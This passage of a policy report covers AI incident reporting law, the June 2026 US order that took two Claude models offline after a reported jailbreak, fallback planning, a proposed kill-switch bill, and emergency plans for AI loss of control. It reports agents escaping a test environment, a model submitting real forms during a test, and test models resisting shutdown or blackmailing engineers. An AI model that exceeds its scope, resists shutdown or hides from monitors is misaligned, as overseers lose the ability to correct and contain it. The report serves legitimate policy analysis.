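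Geller quotes the task force's separate reason for helping that group, which is that organisations "that only a short time ago had reasonable protections" now face a different risk. Punishing a hospital for an attack that no hospital could have stopped would achieve nothing. But a blanket 12-month pause would also cover a hospital that ignored a free repair for half a year, and it would weaken the pressure to improve defences in a year when attacks are growing. Regulators could instead ask what was reasonable on the day of the attack and give credit for a prompt report.

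A safe harbour can also protect the report while leaving the conduct open to punishment, as Australia's "limited use" rule does. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 has a similar rule. Courts can't admit a company's report to CISA as evidence, and regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained only from the report. For AI incidents, a fair version would at least require the company to notify victims and keep its logs, and would leave victims free to claim compensation.

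### Bills in Congress

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share information about digital threats with each other and the government, and CNA reported in November that it was due to expire in December. Renewing it would help with attacks, but the act may not cover a developer's explanation of why its own model sent visa forms, because that probably isn't threat information.

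Several bills have addressed AI incidents more directly. In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, described in *Growth of AI makes legislation necessary to expand safety measures* (Barnabi, 2024), would have created a public database of voluntary reports on AI security and safety incidents, including near misses. It would also have required NIST and CISA to adapt their lists of software flaws to AI, and set up an AI security centre at the NSA. A House bill of the same year, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, was more cautious and would have had NIST consult on whether to collect voluntary reports. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

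Some of the measures the Senate bill proposed exist without it. The NSA had already announced an AI security centre in September 2023, and companies can now send voluntary reports to two agencies. The public database the bill proposed still does not exist, and no AI-specific federal rule requires companies to report.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over information on request. Those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill mainly aims to find dangers before release, so it would not by itself ensure that someone in Philadelphia or Canberra is told when an agent turns up on their website.

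Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due about four weeks later, so any federal reporting duty the task force proposes would be up to the next Congress.

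## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Unlike stock traders, who know in advance what will trigger a trading halt and how long it will last, Anthropic's customers did not know what would trigger a shutdown or how long it would last.

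### Eighteen days offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards that block most requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important computer systems. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

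| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. in Washington | The order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the order |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
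| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed it, threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which was based on a copy that Bloomberg had seen. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

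### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out his two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

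Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied to both a Canadian programmer and a Chinese officer. Both grounds also concern exports, but a customer who sends a question to a model on Anthropic's servers never receives the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export.

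The department's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the department's own rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

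### What the government did not explain

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic says officials told it verbally about a jailbreak, and it later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

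Anthropic had an interest in that result. The company also says that researchers at the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, though this too is Anthropic's account.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said that other departments had not needed to review the letter.

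Without the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse than the Amazon report. Officials also haven't explained why the order covered citizens of allied countries, or what made the models safe to bring back. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to 9to5Mac, the company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Either the filter or the promises could have been the deciding factor. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

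### What customers lost

GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the order and told customers which Claude models still worked. GitLab, a rival platform, was slower. *Duo* (2026), its incident report from the next day, records that everyone who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's chat tool got an error until they manually chose another model. Engineers fixed this by deleting Fable 5 from the list of models.

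The strongest complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government because its team had lost access (The Next Web, 2026). TechSpot quotes the company as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is hard to accept at face value, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Legion could still use Anthropic's other models. The government lifted the order a week later, so the case was no longer urgent.

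There is little public evidence of harm, probably because few customers could have built anything essential on Fable 5 in three days. The loss may have been greater for users of Mythos 5, who defend critical infrastructure and went without the model for two weeks, but little is public about how this affected them. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

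OpenAI's outage of 10 June 2025 better illustrates the sudden loss of an established service. A routine operating system update disconnected many of the processors in OpenAI's servers from the network, and for more than ten hours ChatGPT and the company's service for developers were slow or returned errors. Switching to another OpenAI model did not reliably help because the fault was in the servers, so customers needed another provider rather than just another model, as GitLab's users had.

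### Three suppliers

Customers have few alternatives. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. These three shares alone give 2,770, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that British financial firms named, up from 18% in 2022.

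Concentration also makes backups less dependable. If Anthropic's service failed and its customers moved to the other suppliers in proportion to their size, each would face about two thirds more demand (40 ÷ 60), assuming spending roughly tracks traffic. Some suppliers would probably turn requests away, much as Waymo's remote staff could not answer all their cars at once. A contract with a second supplier is therefore worth more if it reserves capacity.

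A government order can also affect several suppliers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A European bank whose main model and backup are both American could lose access to its newest models because of one government's decisions, a common-mode failure that its engineers can't remove. Spain's central bank, Banco de España (2026), argues that firms outside the US need access to programmes like Glasswing and that Europe should develop its own capabilities. In the meantime, a bank could keep an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did during its investigation.

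### What it takes to switch

Changing a model's name in a program takes minutes, but a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. It may refuse some medical questions, or answer in a format that the next program can't read. The customer has to test it before switching. By the 3/n rule from the first section, showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. If an expert needs two minutes to check each case, that is 100 hours of work.

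Data retention terms may also differ between models. GitHub told customers that Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, but that no data was kept for other Claude models in Copilot. A hospital whose privacy agreements assume that its supplier keeps no data would have to revise them before using Fable 5.

Companies also need to know where they use a model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings. An alias is a label, such as "latest", that points to whichever model the supplier currently recommends. A company that relied on one could have started using a new model on its release date without choosing to, then lost access three days later.

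### Rules for banks and their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and assess whether they depend too heavily on any one of them. For critical functions, they need a tested exit plan, and their contracts must provide for a transition period. European supervisors also directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its 19 companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

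British banks must identify their important services and keep any disruption within limits they set in advance. They must also plan for a "stressed exit", in which a supplier fails or withdraws suddenly. Separate rules in force since January 2025 let the Treasury designate critical suppliers. Those suppliers must then report serious incidents to regulators and customers, and test whether they can withstand severe disruption. A parliamentary committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

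A tested exit plan would have helped a bank on 12 June, whatever the reason for the withdrawal. A transition period in its contract would not have helped, because Anthropic had to obey the government's order at once.

### A fallback for a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a model on a developer's servers to sort 600 referral letters a day by urgency. A nurse takes four minutes to sort one, so sorting a day's letters by hand would take 40 hours, or five nurses on eight-hour shifts.

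When the model stops responding, the hospital's software should hold the letters in a queue and alert a named manager, rather than switch automatically to an untested model. The manager can then switch to another company's model, which staff test every month on 500 old urgent letters. Even if the second model flags all 500 as urgent, it could still miss up to 0.6% of urgent letters. At 60 urgent letters a day, that rate would mean about one missed patient every three days, so nurses should also skim the letters it rates as routine.

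If the second model is unavailable too, nurses sort by hand, beginning with letters that contain agreed warning signs such as chest pain or suspected cancer. The hospital may find only two nurses at short notice, and they can sort 240 letters in a shift. The other 360 have to wait, so the hospital should decide before an outage which letters to sort first.

Nurses can do this only if they are still good at it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. A hospital could guard against such a loss by having nurses sort a random 30 letters a day without seeing the model's answers,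 which would take two hours. Comparing their answers with the model's would also reveal its mistakes.

When the main model returns, the hospital should test it again before relying on it. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic said blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June the government relied on export law because no American law covers the emergency shutdown of an AI model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one on 23 July (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing.

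These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users or suspend individual accounts, and to report a covered incident within 15 days. The bill also tells the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. The last of these measures would matter most to customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes concern about how a shutdown would affect businesses.

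The department could order a company to act once it determined that a covered incident "has occurred". Such incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to save the model and its records, and notify users as far as practicable. It could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

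Lieu argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", and the June order supports his argument. But his bill would not have authorised that order, since a jailbreak found by researchers is not a covered incident. The bill's supporters cite the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that either, because it excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". A court would have to decide whether agents that had left their test environment were still being tested.

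The House referred the bill to committee. Like the other pending bills, it lapses with the current Congress unless it passes first. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI.

### Stopping early or late

A simple calculation helps to weigh the two errors. Suppose that stopping a model costs its users $10 million a day, and that a serious jailbreak would let attackers do $200 million of damage a day. A full stop is better than doing nothing if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 5%. Suppose the developer could instead block only the suspicious kind of request, which would cost users $1 million a day and prevent 90% of the damage. This block is better than doing nothing if the chance exceeds about 0.6%, and better than a full stop if the chance is below 45%. Evidence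 too weak to justify a shutdown can therefore still justify a narrower measure.

In the government's defence, the improved filter did not exist on 12 June, and officials who feared a serious jailbreak could not wait for it. A cyberattack may also do permanent damage, while customers can regain access to a model. These are good reasons for a stop of a few days with a written explanation and an expiry date, but weaker reasons for an open-ended order that lasted 18 days, especially since Anthropic might have been able to widen its existing filters in the meantime.

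Withdrawing a model on weak evidence could also make researchers hesitate to report small flaws, since a report might take the model away from millions of people. Anthropic expects people to keep finding minor jailbreaks in every model, and argues that the standard applied to Fable 5 would halt nearly all new releases. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could set a response in advance for each level, but it should not leave the scoring to the companies.

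The evidence needed to justify stopping an AI system depends on who relies on it. Pausing OpenAI's hacking test after the alert of 27 June would not have disrupted customers, so even weak evidence justified a pause. Stopping a model that hospitals use every day requires stronger evidence, unless those hospitals have a working fallback.

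## Emergency plans for an AI system outside human control

In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off two models within hours because they ran on computers it controlled. Emergency planners also have to consider an AI system that its developer can't switch off. Researchers wrote most of the plans for this case in 2025 or later, and nobody has had to use one yet.

### What counts as loss of control

Four works cover most of this topic. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for the research organisation RAND. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote a "playbook" for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), written for the research group Transformative Futures Institute, proposes a framework for managing these incidents. *Frontier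 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) fits AI into China's existing emergency system.

They define loss of control differently, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, uses another definition. The table shows how each definition applies to the July breach of Hugging Face.

| Source | Meaning of loss of control | Does the July breach count? |
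|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues (2026), adopted by Gruetzemacher | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" | No, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing |
| Somani and colleagues | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | Unclear, because oversight failed but the damage was limited |
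| Stix and colleagues | Three degrees, from "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain) through "bounded" (great harm, containable at great cost) to "strict" (human extinction) | Yes, as a deviation |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI evades its creators and gathers resources to copy itself and gain power | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Any of several behaviours, including working beyond the intended scope or subverting oversight | Yes |

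The bill's definition would probably also cover the Claude model that submitted real visa forms during a test. If officials used "loss of control" for both that incident and a worldwide emergency, the public would soon stop taking the term seriously, a risk Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf". A definition limited to catastrophes would be too narrow, because it would exclude smaller events that responders could learn from.

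The three degrees avoid both problems, but their boundaries are rough. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from earlier literature on scales of severity and persistence, using economic damage as a stand-in for both. This section uses "loss of control" in the narrow sense given in the first row, since the most drastic measures are meant for that case.

### How likely, and how soon

Stix and colleagues argue that society is very unlikely to avoid the threat indefinitely, though they give no probability. They expect AI to keep improving, and companies and governments to give it more critical work and more access. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough resources and access to escape control if something set it off. The trigger could be misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, or an ordinary malfunction,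 which could happen even if misalignment were solved.

The argument shows that the risk accumulates, but not how fast. A 1% annual chance of such an event would mean about a 39% chance over 50 years, while a 0.1% annual chance would mean about 5%. There is no historical record that could be used to choose between these annual rates.

Gruetzemacher calls loss of control a legitimate near-term concern and thinks the next generation of models could operate outside human control. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* cites an October 2026 Axios report that many industry experts expect a major AI incident within six to 12 months. That forecast is weak evidence about loss of control, because the incident could instead be an attack by criminals or another breach like July's.

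Sceptics point out that the best-known warning signs come from artificial tests, such as those cited in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), in which models resisted shutdown or blackmailed fictional engineers. The agents in the 2026 breaches had narrow aims and stopped when their operators shut them down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people will keep many ways of controlling it. They warn that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be more ordinary.

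This is a good argument against giving governments broad powers now, but a much weaker one against preparation that would help in any disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend resilience. The July breach also complicates the sceptical case, since OpenAI was slow to find every copy of the main model. Sceptics can fairly blame poor monitoring rather than a model too clever to contain, but an emergency plan also has to work for organisations with poor monitoring.

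### What each plan asks, and of whom

| | Trigger | Decision-maker | Warning signs | Main gap identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | None agreed; developers should define when to escalate | Developers first, then governments | Deception, self-preservation, copying without permission | No clear threshold for an emergency response |
| Stix and colleagues (Apollo) | A malfunction or misalignment in a state of vulnerability | Those who decide where AI is used and what it may access | AI in critical settings with broad access | No definition that officials can act on |
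| Gruetzemacher (Transformative Futures Institute) | Damage at least as great as containment would cause | Automatic rules for accidents; increasingly senior officials for a hostile AI | Left to other work | Planning stops at prevention |
| Zhang and colleagues (China) | A model reaches a dangerous capability level fixed in advance | The developer, under rules set by regulators | Results of capability tests, suspicious requests, signs of AI copying itself | Too little preparation before a model's release |

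Somani and colleagues ask the most of institutions. They want governments to agree with developers on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. Developers would write escalation procedures and practise them. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no threshold for starting an emergency response, and this is still largely the case. The American state laws set thresholds for sending a report, not for starting a response.

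Stix and colleagues ask deployers to limit what an AI system can reach, because nobody can yet reliably say which abilities would lead to loss of control. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule appointments would check whether the agent needs to send messages outside the hospital, and remove that ability if it doesn't. The hospital can do this without a theory about the agent's intentions. Limiting access also makes a later shutdown less disruptive, since fewer other systems will depend on the agent.

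Chinese officials already have an emergency system to build on. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 divide AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the same four phases as China's response to other disasters:

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Developers decide in advance which safeguards each dangerous capability requires.
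2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Developers test their models repeatedly, and companies that rent out computers watch for AI copying itself.
3. **Response and rescue.** The developer restricts or suspends the model and reports to the authorities.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents.

Most of the steps under each phase are proposals from Zhang and colleagues, not current law. They concentrate on the first two phases, saying they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes, so their plan has the least detail on what to do if prevention fails.

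Thresholds that companies set for themselves can also change. Of 13 Chinese developers in one survey, only three had published the results of their risk tests. Twenty companies from several countries promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so. In February 2026, Anthropic, which wrote the first such framework, dropped its commitment to pause development. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regulators should make the frameworks compulsory.

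### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control from an AI that works against the people trying to stop it, because the two need opposite responses. An accident might involve many AI systems that react to each other faster than anyone can follow, as trading programs did in the flash crash. A circuit breaker suits this case because it separates the systems, lets people investigate, and resets quickly.

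If the AI is hostile, a quick reset is a mistake because the system may resume afterward. Officials would instead escalate in steps, from closer monitoring to wider shutdowns, and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher calls this last stage "threat neutralization" and warns that lifting the restrictions without it leaves officials facing the same threat.

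He sorts containment into three classes:

| Class | What responders restrict |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre, without wider restrictions on infrastructure |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, or autonomous robots |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure such as power and industrial production |

Moving up a class is justified when the damage from the AI is about as large as the damage from the measure. The July breach would need only Class 0 measures.

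Responders can apply this scheme only if they know which case they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not cover how to find out. Hugging Face spent a week believing that people had launched the attack on it. The scheme also fits gradual loss of control poorly. If a country's officials slowly forget how to run its benefits system without AI, the system never suddenly crosses a measured limit, and switching the AI off would not bring back their skills. Regular practice by hand, like that suggested for the hospital's nurses, would do more to preserve those skills.

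### Who declares an emergency

The nearest thing the United States has to a severity scale for AI is its scale for cyber incidents. Matthews lists the six levels in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
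| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have significant consequences |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives |

According to CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), the agencies in the Cyber Response Group, which the White House runs, agree on an event's level on the scale. If they can't agree, the National Security Council decides. At level 3 an event becomes a "significant cyber incident", and the government may set up a temporary team, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, to direct the federal response. The update revises a 2016 plan, and Matthews still described it as a draft in late November 2026.

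The secretary of homeland security can make a separate formal declaration if ordinary resources are likely to be insufficient. The declaration opens a special fund and lapses after 120 days unless the secretary renews it. It provides money and coordination, but no authority to switch off an AI model. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but nobody has tested whether a runaway program would qualify.

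State governors have broader emergency powers. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October 2026 article from the libertarian Cato Institute, raises concerns about them. Many state laws define a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states limited these powers only after governors had used them. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped declarations at 21 days unless legislators extend them.

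The article proposes that governors should need objective, verifiable findings, and that an AI company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. Gruetzemacher similarly wants very high confidence before any Class 2 shutdown, though he concedes that officials may be unable to reach it quickly. But the developer often holds the only evidence. In July the first outside investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, and a real emergency might not allow that long. Officials could act on a developer's evidence alone for a short period, such as 48 hours, after which they would need independent confirmation to continue.

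### Between the agencies

CISA's draft plan divides the federal response by task and gives each task a clear leader, but the division assumes a human attacker and a separate victim.

| Task | Who leads | Difficulty in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Helping victims protect and repair their systems | CISA | Few, if the AI is attacking computers |
| Investigating and disrupting the attacker | The Justice Department and the FBI | The attacker may be a program whose developer is asking for help |
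| Intelligence | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence | The key evidence is in the developer's logs |
| The victim's own response | The victim; the government usually stays out if it is a private company | The developer may be the only party able to stop the AI, and it may not be a victim |
| Effects outside computers, such as closed hospitals | A separate group under a 2003 presidential directive | It depends on the cyber team to say when the danger is over |

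The draft cyber plan covers events on or through a computer network that threaten computers, data or the infrastructure that computers control. National Law Review notes that a control incident could also involve an agent that moves physical machinery without permission or contacts outsiders. If an AI that controls industrial robots stopped obeying its operators without a network breach, officials could reasonably disagree about whether the plan applied.

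Several newer bodies deal with parts of the problem. The National Security Agency and CAISSI, a centre at NIST, take voluntary reports of control incidents. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, set up in October 2026, coordinates cases against criminals, fraudsters and foreign states that misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. That purpose does not cover an AI that nobody is misusing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered a model's withdrawal under export law.

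None of these bodies is clearly responsible for deciding that an AI must stop and making its developer comply. The natural place to settle this is the Super Intelligence Force's report to the president, due around the start of February 2027. Wasinger and Yang write that it will reportedly cover how Washington should respond to AI incidents. Grundy and Sadler's proposed crisis plan for Australia would settle the same question there.

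CISA may also have less to contribute. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) reports that the agency has lost roughly a third of its staff and will give lower priority to "all-hazards" planning, which prepares for disruption whatever its cause. Concentrating on known attackers makes sense for a smaller agency, but all-hazards planning is useful for unfamiliar events such as an AI emergency.

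### What it costs to pull the plug

An AI system needs computers, networks and electricity, so authorities can contain it by restricting them, but hospitals, banks and water companies need them too. Gruetzemacher roughly ranks shutdowns from least to most harmful, starting with data centres, followed by networks, robots, industrial production and electric power. A long power cut could kill people who depend on medical equipment at home. Even a few days without networks could interrupt supplies of food and medicine.

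The CrowdStrike outage gives only a faint idea of what a network shutdown would do, because the power stayed on, the internet worked, and nurses at ECU Health could fall back on mobile phones. By shutting down networks, the government would deliberately cause a common-mode failure that cut off those phones as well as the connections officials need to coordinate the shutdown.

Whether a shutdown is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that cutting a country's data networks costs $20 billion a day, that an uncontained AI would do $400 billion of damage, and that officials see a 30% chance that the threat is real. The shutdown prevents $120 billion of damage on average, so it is worthwhile only if it ends within six days. OpenAI needed ten days to find every copy of one model on computers it largely controlled. Responders searching a whole country's computers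 would probably need longer, and under pressure they might restore the networks too early.

Automatic shutdowns on this scale would also carry the risk of false alarms. If an automatic trigger misfired once in 20 years and the networks stayed down for five days, false alarms alone would cost an average of $5 billion a year. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves circuit breakers mainly for smaller measures. He also says that a breaker should disconnect systems if it fails or someone tampers with it. That is a sound default for a laboratory's test servers, but it could be dangerous for a hospital network, where a false alarm could harm patients.

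### Making a shutdown survivable

To limit these harms, Gruetzemacher proposes preparing society to withstand its own countermeasures. A government would stockpile food and medicine, add backup power, and ensure essential services can run without networks. Officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know people can cope with it.

In the calculation above, suppose that pharmacies can dispense from paper records, shops can take cash, and hospitals can run for weeks on their own power. If this reduces the cost of a shutdown to $5 billion a day, officials could keep the networks off for 24 days instead of six before the costs exceeded the benefits, which would give responders time to do the job properly.

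He also proposes measures to put in place in advance so that people can regain control. People should be able to shut down large power stations and grids by hand, in a way no software can override, and autonomous robots should need regular authorisation from equipment that people control. These measures rely on physical limits, which are meant to hold however clever the AI is.

He adds that good preparation might deter a hostile AI by making the threat of a shutdown credible. This is the most speculative part of the framework, since it assumes a system that weighs its chances much as a hostile state would, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

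A more practical objection is that a less disruptive shutdown is also easier to order by mistake or for political reasons. Reducing the disruption therefore increases the need for rules on who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long. The Cato article calls for such rules.

Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development, and it probably is, but he notes that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Food reserves would also help after a storm, a pandemic or a cyberattack, so even a government that doubts AI will ever escape control has reason to pay for them.

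### What exercises have shown

The best-documented test of the American cyber plan is an exercise that did not involve AI. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes how more than 2,200 people responded over three days in April 2024 to a fictional attack on cloud computing services that mainly affected food and farming. They came from 35 federal departments and agencies, more than 100 companies, 13 states and 11 partner countries.

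Participants in the exercise disagreed about how serious the attack was. CISA and other agencies scored it Orange, but the Cyber Response Group thought an attack of this size should realistically be Red. Some key agencies had lacked the staff or time to contribute to the scoring. The Cyber Response Group recommended setting up the Unified Coordination Group, but the exercise ended before participants could see it fully at work, so the part of the plan meant for the worst incidents went largely untested.

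Other findings are directly relevant to AI. Companies that reported the attack heard nothing back, which made them less willing to report again. The agencies responsible for individual industries mostly lacked the knowledge and resources to help coordinate a technical response. Many customers were surprised by how little their cloud providers could see of what was happening in their systems, and a deployer might find the same of its AI supplier. Participants said existing relationships made coordination work, and in an AI emergency they would need such relationships with AI developers too.

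The first federal exercise on AI incidents was much smaller. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia in June 2024 to discuss a security incident involving an AI-enabled system. One participating company described the scenario as the compromise of a critical AI system, so the AI was the target. The resulting guide, which CISA published in January 2025, helps with sharing information about attacks, but the exercise did not test what officials would do if the AI itself were the source of the danger.

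Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have privately rehearsed scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, telecommunications, power or water. The exercises also covered how to brief Congress after a major incident. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The accounts don't include results, so hospitals, utilities and governments can't yet learn from the exercises.

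The June order to Anthropic and the July breach tested small parts of the plans in practice, but neither required anyone to restrict a network that the public depends on.

A useful next exercise would bring together a developer, a hospital, a bank, an electricity company and the responsible officials. It would give them a developer's unconfirmed warning and ask who may order a shutdown, and how the hospital would treat its patients on the third day. The hospital could then test its answer by disconnecting one ward from the network for an afternoon, with extra staff standing by. American and Chinese officials could also use their new AI incident channel to practise sending each other unconfirmed warnings.
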